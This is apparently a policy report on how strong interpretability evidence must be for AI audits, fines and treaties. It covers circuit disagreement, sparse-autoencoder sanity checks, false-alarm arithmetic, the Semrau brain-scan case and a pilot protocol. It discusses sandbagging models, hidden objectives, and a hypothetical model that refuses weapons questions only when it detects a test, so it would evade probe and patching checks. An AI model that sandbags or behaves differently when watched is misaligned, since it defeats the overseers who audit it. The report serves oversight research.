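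Mahale again used GPT-2 small and the John and Mary task, and took every setting from published software. The plan, fixed in advance, produced 15,840 working combinations of these settings, of which 7,561 yielded a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers mattered most and how many components took part. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. Some differences were fundamental, as 48% of the statements attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers and 44% to late ones.

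| What the analysts agree on beforehand | Pairs of statements that still differ |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% |
| Metric | 59% |
| How to disable components | 70% |
| Method of finding the circuit | 70% |
| How to corrupt the prompts | 71% |
| Size of the circuit | 27% |

Much of the agreement in the last row comes from the largest circuits, with 5,000 or 10,000 connections, which all led to the same statement, probably because they include so much of the network that no other statement was possible. Among circuits of equal size with up to 2,000 connections, between 34% and 58% of pairs still differed, so the last row is weaker evidence of a solution than it appears. At equal sizes, the circuits agreed more than random ones, so they contain some information.

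Mahale proposes a test for whether an explanation is stable enough to submit. The analyst lists all the settings a competent person could defend, runs the analysis with each, and calculates π*, the share of settings that produce the most common statement. The explanation passes if π* ≥ 1 − α, where α is the disagreement the regulator will tolerate. In this experiment the explanation failed, because π* was 0.41 and even the loosest tolerance, α = 0.2, required 0.8. A company could improve its result by listing few settings, although Mahale requires a published source for each one. Agreement also doesn't make a statement true, because every setting could produce the same mistake.

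This is a single study of one small, old model, and Mahale devised the rule it uses for writing statements. More than half of the combinations produced no circuit, and a disproportionate share of those that did used one metric. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the study on a second model.

Different circuits could also be harmless if they did the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues found such circuits in five models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights, which had to copy sequences of common or rare tokens. Connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others, although the 75 resulting circuits looked specialised. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. The researchers also trained small networks that did use different components for two different rules, and their tests detected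 the difference.

Mahale's circuits were not interchangeable in this way. Two circuits gave the same verdict on about 60% of individual prompts, barely more than chance would produce, given how often each was right. The studies used different tasks, and Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the inputs while Mahale mostly varied the method, so both findings could be correct. A verifier who receives two different circuits therefore can't assume that one analyst made a mistake, or that the difference is unimportant. Testing each circuit on the other's prompts would help settle whether either is true.

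Better techniques would remove only part of the disagreement. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that a component's importance varies from one prompt to the next even when researchers calculate it exactly. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) removed nearly all other sources of error by studying networks so small that every possible circuit could be checked. One network computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Different algorithms also passed the strictest causal tests on the same network.

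This matters most when an auditor claims that a model lacks something. An auditor might find a circuit that fully accounts for a model's refusals and contains nothing suspicious. If other circuits account for the refusals equally well, the auditor has not shown that the model lacks a second mechanism, such as one that checks for signs of a test.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses the narrower problem that discovered circuits can change substantially when a researcher replaces the example prompts with equivalent ones. Its method aims to guarantee that circuits stay stable under such changes. That would make it easier for a second analyst to reproduce a result, but a stable circuit can still be the wrong explanation.

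### Results from networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had run thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results from neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery have all produced plausible explanations of these networks.

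In one demonstration, a probe used the activations of a randomised language model to classify 300 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with better than chance accuracy. A random network still passes on information about the words it receives, and a probe can learn which words tend to appear in negative reviews. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the network has learned to recognise opinions.

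A simple safeguard is to run the same method on the trained network and on a randomised copy, and to count only the difference. Researchers can also randomise a few layers at a time, or use a partly trained version, to find out where a result comes from. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes passing such a test as a low bar, and it separates four kinds of error that need different remedies:

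- The result is noisy and would change with different data or another random starting point.
- Even the best explanation of the chosen type fits the network badly.
- Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- The researcher has measured something other than what the conclusion is about, as when a probe finds a concept and the report says that the model uses it.

More data and proper statistics mainly help with the first. Comparing the network with randomised ones often exposes the last. Incompatible explanations are harder to deal with, and researchers may need to intervene in the network in more specific ways to tell them apart.

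Explanations can also fail when the inputs change. A circuit or probe may match the model on the prompts researchers used to find it but not on others. Lan and colleagues recommend testing on data outside the original set and reporting failures. The prompts that matter to a verifier are those from real use, which the developer knows much better than an outsider does.

### Benchmarks and the trouble with sparse autoencoders

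Benchmarks let researchers compare methods on the same problems. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, has one track for finding circuits and another for finding where a network represents a given variable. Its private test sets make cheating harder. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that a method that estimates the importance of connections from gradients performed best on average at finding circuits. InterpBench offers 86 partly artificial networks with known circuits. AuditBench measures whether a method helps an investigator, which MIB and InterpBench do not.

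Sparse autoencoders have their own benchmark, SAEBench, but a good score on the usual tests may mean less than it seems to. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations by adding together a few of 3,200 known features at a time. Some features appeared often and others very rarely, as in real models. Four leading kinds of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the features they recovered were the most frequent ones. An auditor looking for a hidden objective may need to find a feature that is active in very few conversations, which is the kind these autoencoders were worst at recovering.

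Nobody has a list of the true features in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with restricted ones. They fixed the features' directions at random values in some, fixed the patterns that activate the features at random values in others, and let the directions move only slightly from a random start in the rest. The tests used activations from small Google and Meta models.

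| Test | Ordinary autoencoders | Handicapped autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in activations accounted for | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well automatic labels fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well a few features identify a known concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How precisely changing features edits the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The results show that these tests can barely distinguish random features from learned ones, so a vendor could not use high scores to prove that a tool finds real features. They don't show that random features are as good as learned ones, because an autoencoder whose directions can move slightly can still learn something.

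Real features can also miss cases. The feature for words starting with "S" that was usually inactive on "short" is probably an example of absorption. If a separate feature for the word "short" is active, the autoencoder can reduce its sparsity penalty by leaving the general one inactive, since every "short" starts with "S". Researchers can check for absorption by counting how many known examples of a concept fail to activate its feature. Lan and colleagues also warn that autoencoders trained from different random starting points can produce different features, so a feature that appears in only one run deserves less trust.

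Sparse autoencoders have also disappointed in practical use. Seth and Sankarapu cite several studies in which the autoencoders did worse than simple linear probes, and others in which changing features did not steer a model reliably. The probes may do better because they learn from labelled examples of the exact concept someone wants to detect, whereas an autoencoder has to find useful concepts without labels and loses part of the activations when it rebuilds them.

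Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after results of this kind. Seth and Sankarapu describe a wider shift at the company, from trying to reverse-engineer models towards "pragmatic" interpretability, in which researchers judge a method by whether it helps with a particular task. They name Anthropic as the main counterexample.

The pragmatic approach suits verifiers in one respect, because they can measure a probe's error rate in detecting requests for help with weapons without having to find a single correct circuit. But a probe detects only what someone has thought to train it for. Sparse autoencoders can suggest possibilities nobody had considered, as they did in AuditBench with the model that was sceptical of AI regulation. If developers mostly improve tools for known problems, verifiers will have better evidence about those problems but not much more about hidden objectives.

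### The missing standards

Some rules already require explanations without specifying how good they must be. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to "correctly interpret" its output. Seth and Sankarapu point out that the article sets no threshold for accuracy and specifies no way to check it. A company could arguably comply by providing a saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of an input that supposedly influenced the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites research in which such maps still looked convincing after researchers randomised the model's weights.

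Standards bodies have mostly worked at a more general level. NIST, the US standards agency, published four principles for explainable AI in 2021, one of which is that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached its output. ISO and IEC, the main international bodies, have a technical specification, TS 6254, on the aims of explainability and approaches to it. The European Commission has asked the European bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act, including on transparency and human oversight. An auditor who accepts the principle that explanations should be accurate still has to decide which metric to use in activation patching and how to corrupt a prompt. Lan and colleagues conclude that interpretability still lacks a widely accepted and consistently enforced way of auditing experiments.

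Standards from other fields could serve as models for judging interpretability methods. In 2001, biologists published MIAME, a list of the minimum information that researchers should report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of thousands of genes at once. The list was meant to let other scientists interpret, repeat and compare the results. Medicine has GRADE, a system for rating how certain a body of evidence is.

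An interpretability version of MIAME would be fairly easy to write. Lan and colleagues already list most of what it would contain, such as the exact model version, prompts, method of corruption, metric, thresholds, random seeds and code. With these, a second analyst could have traced many of the disagreements described above to particular choices. A version of GRADE would be harder, because raters would have to agree on how much less to trust a finding that, for example, nobody had tested on a randomised network. That is difficult to judge because researchers rarely learn the true mechanism inside a large model, whereas doctors can compare a treatment's predicted effects with what happens to patients.

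### Continuous review

Lan and colleagues propose that researchers share work on an online platform, rather than have a committee write the rules now. The platform would host work that rarely becomes a paper, such as replications, failed attempts, partial results and criticism of a single graph. Much of this work is already in forum comments, chat servers and private messages, where newcomers can't easily find it. One forum commenter reported that the circuit for the John and Mary task did much worse under a stricter test than in the original paper.

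Researchers would use this material to propose and debate guidelines, which they could revise at any time. Professional auditors could consult these guidelines. The platform would also record what each claim depends on. If someone showed that a metric was faulty, the platform would lower the confidence assigned to claims that relied on it and alert people following those claims. AI agents would help to trace these connections and rerun code, and people would check the agents' work.

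The plan depends on a community that does not yet exist. Checking other people's experiments brings little prestige. Lan and colleagues hope to make it count towards a career by giving researchers public profiles of their reviews and replications, but this will work only if employers and universities value those profiles. Researchers could also concentrate on popular claims and ignore obscure but important ones.

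Scoring claims requires someone to judge how strongly one result supports another, and a calculated probability can make that judgement look more exact than it is. Lan and colleagues say people should treat the scores as suggestions. They also propose that an AI model could assess whether users have justified their votes, which would give auditors another system to check.

Lan and colleagues argue that it is not too early to set standards for interpretability, even though its methods change quickly, because general techniques such as activation patching will last, just as good programming habits have outlived particular software tools. They want minimal guidelines, open to revision, and say that nobody should rely on an auditing system until researchers have tested it in practice. Revisable guidelines are sensible for research but awkward for regulation. A company needs to know which version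 applied when it tested its model, and a regulator can't easily punish a breach of a document that anyone may propose to change at any time. Lan and colleagues leave open who would govern the guidelines and how anyone would enforce them.

An open platform also works best for open models. Anyone can repeat an experiment on GPT-2, but an auditor who finds that a probe fails on a closed frontier model may not be allowed to publish the activations that prove it. The shared record could then consist mostly of results on small public models, with very few on the models that regulators most need to check.

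## How strong must the evidence be for a licence, a sanction or a treaty?

Agreed methods would make findings easier to compare, but a verifier would still have to decide what to do about each one. If half of a probe's alarms are false, an alarm could be strong enough evidence to justify examining a model more closely but far too weak to justify fining the company that built it.

### Which mistake is worse?

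Suppose that, after seeing all the evidence, a verifier puts the probability that a model is bad at P. "Bad" here means that the model has the fault in question, such as a hidden objective. Let F be the cost of acting against a good model and M the cost of failing to act against a bad one. Acting is better on average when P × M > (1 − P) × F, which is the same as

P > F / (F + M).

The ratios in this table are only illustrations.

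| Decision | Cost of acting wrongly | Cost of failing to act | Who has to prove the case | F : M | Act if P is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening an inquiry | Staff time, some disclosure | Nobody examines the fault | The regulator, who needs only grounds for suspicion | 1 : 19 | 5% |
| Delaying a release | Lost revenue, an advantage for rivals | The public gets a dangerous model | Under a licence, the developer | 1 : 4 | 20% |
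| Fining a company | An innocent company pays | A violator keeps its gains | The regulator | 1 : 1 or higher | 50% or more |
| Accusing a state | The treaty may collapse | A rival may gain a decisive lead | The accuser | Both very high | No clear figure |

American civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, which fits the formula when wrongly accepting a claim is as harmful as wrongly rejecting it. A regulator might want a higher standard for large fines. In the inspection game, false alarms hurt innocent parties and give everyone less reason to comply.

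The formula doesn't help much in deciding whether to accuse a state, because a false accusation and a missed violation could both be disastrous. The accusing state also has to persuade other countries, without a judge to decide the case. It would probably start by asking for an explanation or another inspection, which is closer to opening an inquiry than to making an accusation. Its government would then have to make a political judgement about any remaining doubt.

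Who bears the burden of proof matters as much as how strong the evidence must be. Doubts about an interpretability tool count against release if the developer has to show that its model is safe, but they favour the company if a regulator has to show that it broke the law. None of the EU, Californian or New York rules requires a licence, though the EU's Code of Practice comes close by making developers justify each release.

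A licence and a fine also depend on different kinds of claim, because a developer seeking a licence has to show that a fault is absent, while a regulator imposing a fine has to show that one is present. The regulator can use an interpretability result as a lead, as AuditBench's investigator did with the model that was sceptical of AI regulation. A court could have relied on that model's answers and ignored the features that prompted the investigator's questions. There is no equivalent way to confirm an interpretability result that finds no fault.

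### Brain scans in court

If a regulator offered a probe reading as evidence in an American federal court, the judge would apply the test from the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. Judges ask whether the technique can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its error rate is, what standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. The test doesn't bind the European Commission or a treaty body, but they would have good reason to ask the same questions.

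The nearest precedent is lie detection by brain scan. Lorne Semrau, who owned two companies that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes, was charged with healthcare fraud. His lawyer arranged for the company Cephos to scan his brain while he answered questions about his billing. The first scan indicated that he was truthful, but the second, on a related charge, indicated that he was lying. Cephos blamed fatigue and repeated the second scan two weeks later, and he passed.

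The trial court refused to admit the fMRI lie-detection results. According to Stanford Law School's *fMRI Lie Detection Fails Its First Hearing on Reliability*, the magistrate judge found that the method passed on testability and peer review but failed on error rates, standards and acceptance. In *United States v. Lorne Semrau*, Stranch (2012) gave the appeals court's reasons for upholding the decision. In laboratory studies, volunteers pretended to steal a ring or a watch and then lied about it for a small reward. The method's accuracy was between 86% and 97%, but fell to 71% in a study with a more realistic crime. Nobody had measured the error rate for people accused of real crimes, and it might not be measurable, because only Semrau knew whether he was lying.

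Interpretability claims are easier to test than claims based on brain scans. Researchers can plant a flaw in a model and see whether a method finds it. They can also copy the model, change its activations and rerun it as often as they need. But some interpretability claims are easier to test than others. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods on whether their claims can be proved wrong, whether others can reproduce them and whether they predict anything. None meets all three criteria. Probes come closest, with a "yes" for reproducibility and a "maybe" for the other two. Sparse autoencoders also get a "maybe" for those two, but fail on reproducibility.

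Error rates are a bigger problem. Langleben and Moriarty (2012), writing about brain scans, concluded that the "known error rate" is the key concept linking legal and scientific standards. Interpretability researchers have measured error rates mostly on planted flaws and on lies that models were instructed to tell, and detectors did far worse on unprompted lies. The magistrate judge in Semrau's case found the same weakness in brain-scan research, quoting Cephos's own researchers, who had written that participants in every study until then had been told to deceive.

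Interpretability fails on standards because it still lacks the agreed guidelines that Lan and colleagues call for. Courts have reason to care about this. After Semrau's third scan, the magistrate judge wondered whether a fourth would have found him deceptive again. Without a fixed protocol, a company could likewise try ten probes on its model and submit only the one that gave the best result.

Researchers accept some interpretability claims more readily than others. Few would dispute that a probe can read some information from a model's activations, but researchers disagree about sparse autoencoders, and they do not generally agree that finding no sign of a fault shows the fault is absent.

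The appeals court had further reasons that also apply to audits. The prosecution had not known about the scans, so it could not suggest questions or watch. Semrau had risked nothing, because his side would never have released an unfavourable result. The scans also measured only whether he was truthful overall, and Cephos's chief executive admitted that Semrau might have lied on some of the most important questions. Similarly, a low average score from a deception probe would not establish whether a model had been honest on a particular question.

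Courts are not always this careful. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) examines criminal cases that used TrueAllele, a proprietary program for analysing DNA. Courts overwhelmingly refused to make the company disclose how the program works, whichever legal test they applied. Nebraska's supreme court accepted the program as generally reliable without independent testing of its source code, although testability is part of the *Daubert* test and was central to the defence's argument. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (2026) argues that many AI tools can fall short of *Daubert* without thorough independent validation. So a court might admit a weak interpretability tool based on its maker's own tests.

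*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) presents a draft of Rule 707, a proposed federal rule that would apply similar reliability requirements to AI output that a party offers without an expert witness. The rule could plausibly cover one AI model's description of another's activations. Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing side have access to it. They should usually reject a result if nobody can explain how the system reached it, but studies showing a low error rate can overcome this objection. On that approach, a verifier would not need a complete theory of why a probe works, as long as it could show how often the probe fails.

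In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the draft until it had heard from technical experts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that any version of the rule is more than three years away at the earliest.

### Why half of the alarms could be false

Even a tool with a known and low error rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. If 100 of 10,000 models are bad, a test that catches 95% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 95 bad models and 99 good ones.

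| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad models | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good models | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 194 | 9,806 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 194 flagged models are bad, or 49%. The 1% error rate applies to so many good models that it produces more alarms than the bad models do. If π is the share of models that are bad, p the chance of catching a bad model and q the chance of wrongly flagging a good one, the probability that a flagged model is bad is

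P = πp / (πp + (1 − π)q).

An alarm from this test would easily justify an inquiry or a delay under the thresholds above, but would fall just short of "more likely than not". The result depends heavily on π. If one model in ten were bad, 91% of the flagged models would be bad, compared with 9% if one in a thousand were bad.

There are far fewer than 10,000 frontier models, but the same probabilities apply to a single one. However, nobody knows π for something like a hidden objective. A verifier can raise π by testing only models that have already given cause for concern, and can also run a second test on the flagged models. If the second test were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would flag about 90 of the 95 bad models and 1 of the 99 good ones. Nearly 99% of the models that failed both tests would then be bad. That might be enough for a fine, but the two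 tests together would miss about 10 bad models instead of 5.

The error rate among good models is different from the chance that an alarm is false, but the two are easy to confuse. Cephos reported that a "deceptive" result on its lie-detection test was only 6% accurate for a person claiming to tell the truth. The figure appears to come from a study in which the method cleared only 6% of truthful people. That rate alone doesn't show how many of the people it flagged were lying, which also depends on how many liars were tested. A statistician called by the prosecution testified that the claim was mathematically incorrect.

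Governments have faced this problem when screening their own staff for spies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) warned that an agency might have to sacrifice the careers of many loyal employees to improve its chance of catching one threat, or spend heavily on investigating everyone who failed the test. Screening is also harder than investigating a known event, because the questions have to be generic. Scanning an AI system for any hidden objective is harder than checking for a particular one for the same reason.

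The cleared models look much more reassuring, since only 5 of the 9,806 are bad, or about 0.05%. But that rate is low partly because 99% of the models were good before testing. If half had been bad, about 5% of the cleared models would be bad too. A licensing authority would also have to consider how much harm the five bad models that were cleared could do. Five might be acceptable if the fault were flattery, but not if it were willingness to help with a weapon.

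### How many test models would it take?

The example assumes that the verifier knows p and q, but estimating them takes a lot of testing. Suppose a tool found the planted behaviour in all 56 AuditBench models. If the models were independent tests and the tool's true miss rate were m, the probability of a perfect score would be (1 − m)⁵⁶, which is 5% when m is 5.2%. So even after a perfect score, the verifier could only conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 5%.

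However, the models aren't independent, because AuditBench contains four versions of each of 14 behaviours, and a tool that finds one version is more likely to find the others. If we count each behaviour, rather than each model, as one independent test, a perfect score is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 19%.

Measuring the false-alarm rate takes even more test models, because the acceptable rate is lower. To show that its rate is below 1%, a tool has to examine about 300 clean models without an alarm. If it gives one alarm, the number rises to 473. A tool that wrongly flags exactly 1% of clean models would pass the 300-model trial only about 5% of the time. A tool would need a true rate of about 0.1% to have roughly a three-in-four chance of passing.

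Testing on fewer clean models leaves the false-alarm rate less certain, which makes an alarm weaker evidence that a model is bad. After 59 clean models without an alarm, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 5%. At that rate, only 16% of the flagged models in the example would be bad. In the practice round of the sandbagging game, the auditors accused none of the three harmless models, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 63%.

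Finding 300 clean models could be difficult. Researchers know that a model organism has a fault because they put it there, but they can only assume that an ordinary model has none. They could fine-tune 300 harmless variants of one open model, but a tool that works on one variant will probably work on the rest, which is the same problem as with AuditBench's four versions.

These calculations also cover only faults like the ones in the test. If natural hidden objectives are more diffuse than planted ones, a tool could find 1,000 planted objectives in a row and still miss most natural ones, and the confidence limits would not reflect this. Brain-scan researchers found that accuracy fell when they made the crime more realistic. Interpretability researchers could similarly vary how realistic their planted flaws are and measure how quickly their tools get worse, but they can't be sure that the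 most realistic version is realistic enough.

### A pilot with fixed rules

Seth and Sankarapu propose a six-part pilot, voluntary for evaluators and developers, that would at least give interpretability evidence a standard form.

| Part | What it requires | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | "The model reliably does X in context C", where the verifier can check X on test cases it controls | Vague assurances |
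| 2. Evidence | Results from a probe, from activation patching, and from comparing the model before and after safety training | Reliance on one method |
| 3. Thresholds | Minimum scores that an independent party fixes in advance | Moving the goalposts |
| 4. Secure enclave | The verifier repeats the analysis without being able to copy the weights | Theft of the model |
| 5. Compute limit | A fixed budget, such as one day on an H100, an Nvidia AI chip | Endless searching by the verifier, rising costs for the developer |
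| 6. Publication | A report whether or not the verifier could reproduce the results | Hiding failures |

In their example, a developer claims that its model refuses to give detailed help with making bioweapons. The developer supplies a probe that uses the model's activations to recognise requests for such help. It also identifies components that cause the refusals by showing that the model refuses less when they are disabled. Finally, it shows that the probe's direction, or the circuit these components form, emerged during safety training. The developer also submits ordinary refusal rates.

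This would fix much of what went wrong in Semrau's case. With thresholds set in advance and a duty to publish, Cephos could not have quietly discarded a bad scan. Both sides would also have known exactly which claim was being tested.

The thresholds are less convincing. The probe needs an AUROC (the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one) of at least 0.95. Seth and Sankarapu based this on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' results for deception, which are a weak guide to how well a probe for bioweapons requests should perform.

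A probe could also meet the threshold and still be a poor detector. Suppose the scores of positive and negative examples form two bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.95 then means that the averages of the two curves are 2.33 standard deviations apart. To wrongly flag only 1% of the negative examples, the verifier has to set the cut-off 2.33 standard deviations above their average. That is also the average of the positive examples, so the probe catches only half of them. It would flag 149 of the 10,000 models in the earlier example, of which 50 would be bad, and would clear the other 50 bad ones. Catching 95% of the bad models at a false-alarm rate of 1%, as in that example, would take an AUROC of about 0.9975.

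The protocol doesn't set a minimum number of test cases either. With 50 positive and 50 negative examples, a measured AUROC of 0.95 has a margin of error of roughly 0.04.

For activation patching, the effect has to be at least 1.5 standard deviations of the refusal rate. If a model refuses 98% of requests on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between batches of prompts, a fall to 95% is enough. Components whose removal has so little effect hardly explain why the model refuses. The comparison before and after training only has to show a positive difference of any size. If safety training had no effect, random variation would still produce a positive difference about half the time.

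These weaknesses would be fairly easy to correct. A verifier could require a minimum detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, a meaningful drop in refusals, and a difference too large to attribute to chance. Seth and Sankarapu already let the parties agree on stricter thresholds, but not looser ones.

The whole pilot would be harder to run on a frontier model. Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and small patching experiments are feasible now in secure enclaves for models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights. They call full patching on models with more than 405 billion weights aspirational, along with any comparison that needs the model from before safety training. Regulators might therefore have only one or two of the three lines of evidence for the models that worry them most. Seth and Sankarapu still hope that by 2028 a developer could submit to the EU a certificate from a 72-hour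 audit that includes the probe's AUROC and the size of the patching effect.

### Could all three methods fail together?

Probes can pick up the wrong thing, and patching can point to the wrong component, so three lines of evidence might look more rigorous than one without being so. Seth and Sankarapu call this the strongest objection to their proposal. They reply that no single line is decisive, and that agreement between independent lines is better evidence than any one method alone.

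The reply depends on their untested assumption that the methods are "independent". Suppose each method wrongly passes 20% of bad models. If their mistakes are independent, all three pass the same bad model only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 20%. If half of each method's mistakes have a shared cause that makes all three fail together, it is about 10%, more than twelve times the rate with independent mistakes.

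The methods in the pilot overlap considerably. They examine the same model on similar prompts, and the verifier follows code that the developer published. The before-and-after comparison tracks the probe direction or circuit that the other two methods identified, so if they identified the wrong one, the comparison also measures the wrong thing.

Santos-Grueiro's model B, which refuses weapons questions whenever a conversation looks like a test, shows how all three kinds of evidence could fail. A probe can detect that B distinguishes weapons questions from others, which it must do to refuse them. Disabling the components that produce its refusals would make it refuse less, and those components could easily have emerged during safety training. B could therefore pass all three checks, because they examine the mechanism that produces refusals and not the additional one that turns them off. To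 catch B, the verifier would have to look for that second mechanism or question B in a conversation that doesn't look like a test.

The pilot accepts only claims that the verifier can check on its own test cases. This excludes the claim that a model has no hidden objective, even though such claims are the main concern of Seth and Sankarapu's paper. The pilot would therefore mostly add detail to claims about observable behaviour, which is useful but leaves most of the audit gap open.

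A developer could also train a model to pass the tests. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a company might produce a representation that probes read easily, or a neat refusal circuit, that has little effect on the model's behaviour when customers use it. They chose three lines of evidence partly because faking all three at once is harder, and they say that any future standard should be designed to withstand gaming.

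Researchers could measure how often the methods fail together by running all three on model organisms, including models like B, and counting the bad ones that pass all three. To show that this happens with less than 1% of bad models, they would again need to test about 300 and find none that pass. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their view if pilots found the three methods no better than good behavioural tests at distinguishing aligned models from sophisticated misaligned ones. If interpretability evidence can't be made reproducible enough, they want governments to ask developers to prove narrower claims.

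### Evidence in a safety case

Interpretability evidence need not be as strong when it is one piece of evidence among many in a safety case. Safety cases began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that interpretability could help construct safety cases for AI systems "if thorough enough".

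One common type of safety case is an inability case, which argues that a model can't do something dangerous. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines one for cyberattacks. The main claim might be that the model can't give attackers meaningful help. The argument for it could rest on two smaller claims, that the model failed a demanding set of tests and that the tests revealed everything it can do. Sandbagging, where a model fails on purpose, would undermine the second claim. To rule it out, a developer could show that fine-tuning barely raised the scores, that the transcripts look like honest attempts and that a probe found no sign of deliberate failure. The probe is then one of three pieces of evidence for one part of the second claim, so if it turned out to be worthless, the argument would be weaker but would not collapse.

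Suppose a tool catches 80% of bad models and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If other evidence has already reduced the probability that a model is bad to 2%, a clean reading lowers it to about 0.4%. If the tool is the only evidence and the probability starts at 50%, a clean reading lowers it only to 17%. To lower it from 50% to 0.4% with the tool alone, the tool could miss no more than about 0.4% of bad models. To show that it meets this standard, testers would have to run it on more than 700 bad models without a miss.

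The calculation assumes that the tool's mistakes are independent of the mistakes in the other evidence. That possible independence is a good reason to include interpretability. If all the other evidence in a safety case comes from behavioural tests, a model that recognises tests could defeat them all, whereas a probe might fail for different reasons. In the sandbagging game, for example, Cedar's transcripts looked innocent but its deception scores were raised.

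A probe can also be one of the safety measures the argument describes. In a control case, the evidence would be how often harmful actions get past the probe and the other monitors during the red team's attacks. Nobody would have to show that the probe detects "deception" itself, as long as it works on the harmful actions.

The people who approve a safety case may not understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that time pressure and AI-written documents can produce a convincing case that nobody has thought through. They want decision-makers to show that they can explain the argument, predict its consequences, challenge it and revise it, and to list what they don't understand. They tried the approach on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its code. They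 also designed tests of understanding for the people in charge, but have not yet given the tests to anyone.

Their method also involves looking for "felicitous falsehoods", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for simplifications that are strictly false but true enough for the purpose. For example, calling a direction in a model's activations "deception" may be true enough for choosing which transcripts people should read, but not for telling a regulator that the model is honest. Anyone who included a probe in a safety case would have to state its intended use and explain why the simplification was acceptable for that use.

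Barrett and colleagues stress that establishing the reliability expected of aircraft takes far more rigour than establishing everyday reliability. Developers with a lot of other evidence can provide part of that rigour without interpretability. A state checking a rival has fewer alternatives, because it may not be able to trust the rival's test records, interview its staff or rely on its monitoring. The less other evidence the state has, the more it must rely on examining the model's internals.

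## How can an outsider examine a model without taking its secrets?

A verifier who examines a model's internals gets close to what the developer most wants to protect. Anyone who copies the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. A few sentences can reveal training methods that rivals would like to know. Records of real use contain users' conversations, and activations computed from a conversation can reveal its contents. Audit findings can also do harm. If an auditor publishes which components produce a model's refusals, anyone who has the weights knows what to disable. A published list of prompts that a probe misses can help anyone with an account evade the probe.

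Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety information private. It could help malicious actors, or it is commercially sensitive, like details of computing power and training. Sharing secrets with an evaluator also means they can be stolen from the evaluator. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had left open by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

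### Why white-box access exposes more than queries

Llama-3.1-8B chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 128,000, so a token carries at most 17 bits, or about 2 bytes. Each of the model's 32 layers produces 4,096 activations per token. That makes 131,072 numbers, or about 262,000 bytes at 2 bytes each. Someone who records all the activations gets more than 120,000 times as much data as someone who reads the text.

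Some of that data can reveal the weights themselves. Within each layer, the model repeatedly multiplies a list of activations x by a matrix of weights W to get a new list, y = Wx. Suppose a verifier may record both x and y for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. After 4,096 sufficiently different tokens, or roughly 3,000 words of text, the verifier can arrange the lists as the columns of two matrices, X and Y, and calculate

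W = YX⁻¹.

A verifier with unrestricted access to activations could rebuild much of the model without downloading it, although rounding would make the reconstruction slightly less accurate and larger matrices would require more text.

A developer can make a model's weights harder to steal by limiting how much data leaves its systems. According to Rinberg, a researcher at Anthropic, the company has adopted upload limits for this purpose because weights take up far more space than text. At one byte per weight, a model with 400 billion weights fills 400 gigabytes, so a thief limited to one gigabyte a day would need more than a year to copy it. The same idea works for audits. If a verifier's code can return only yes or no to 1,000 questions, it can reveal at most 1,000 bits, compared with 3.2 trillion in the weights.

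However, limiting how much information an outsider can take away does little to protect training methods. A rival can learn from a single bit whether an expensive experiment worked. So someone, usually an employee of the developer, has to decide which findings are safe to share.

| Arrangement | What reaches the verifier | What the verifier takes on trust | Largest model so far |
|---|---|---|---|
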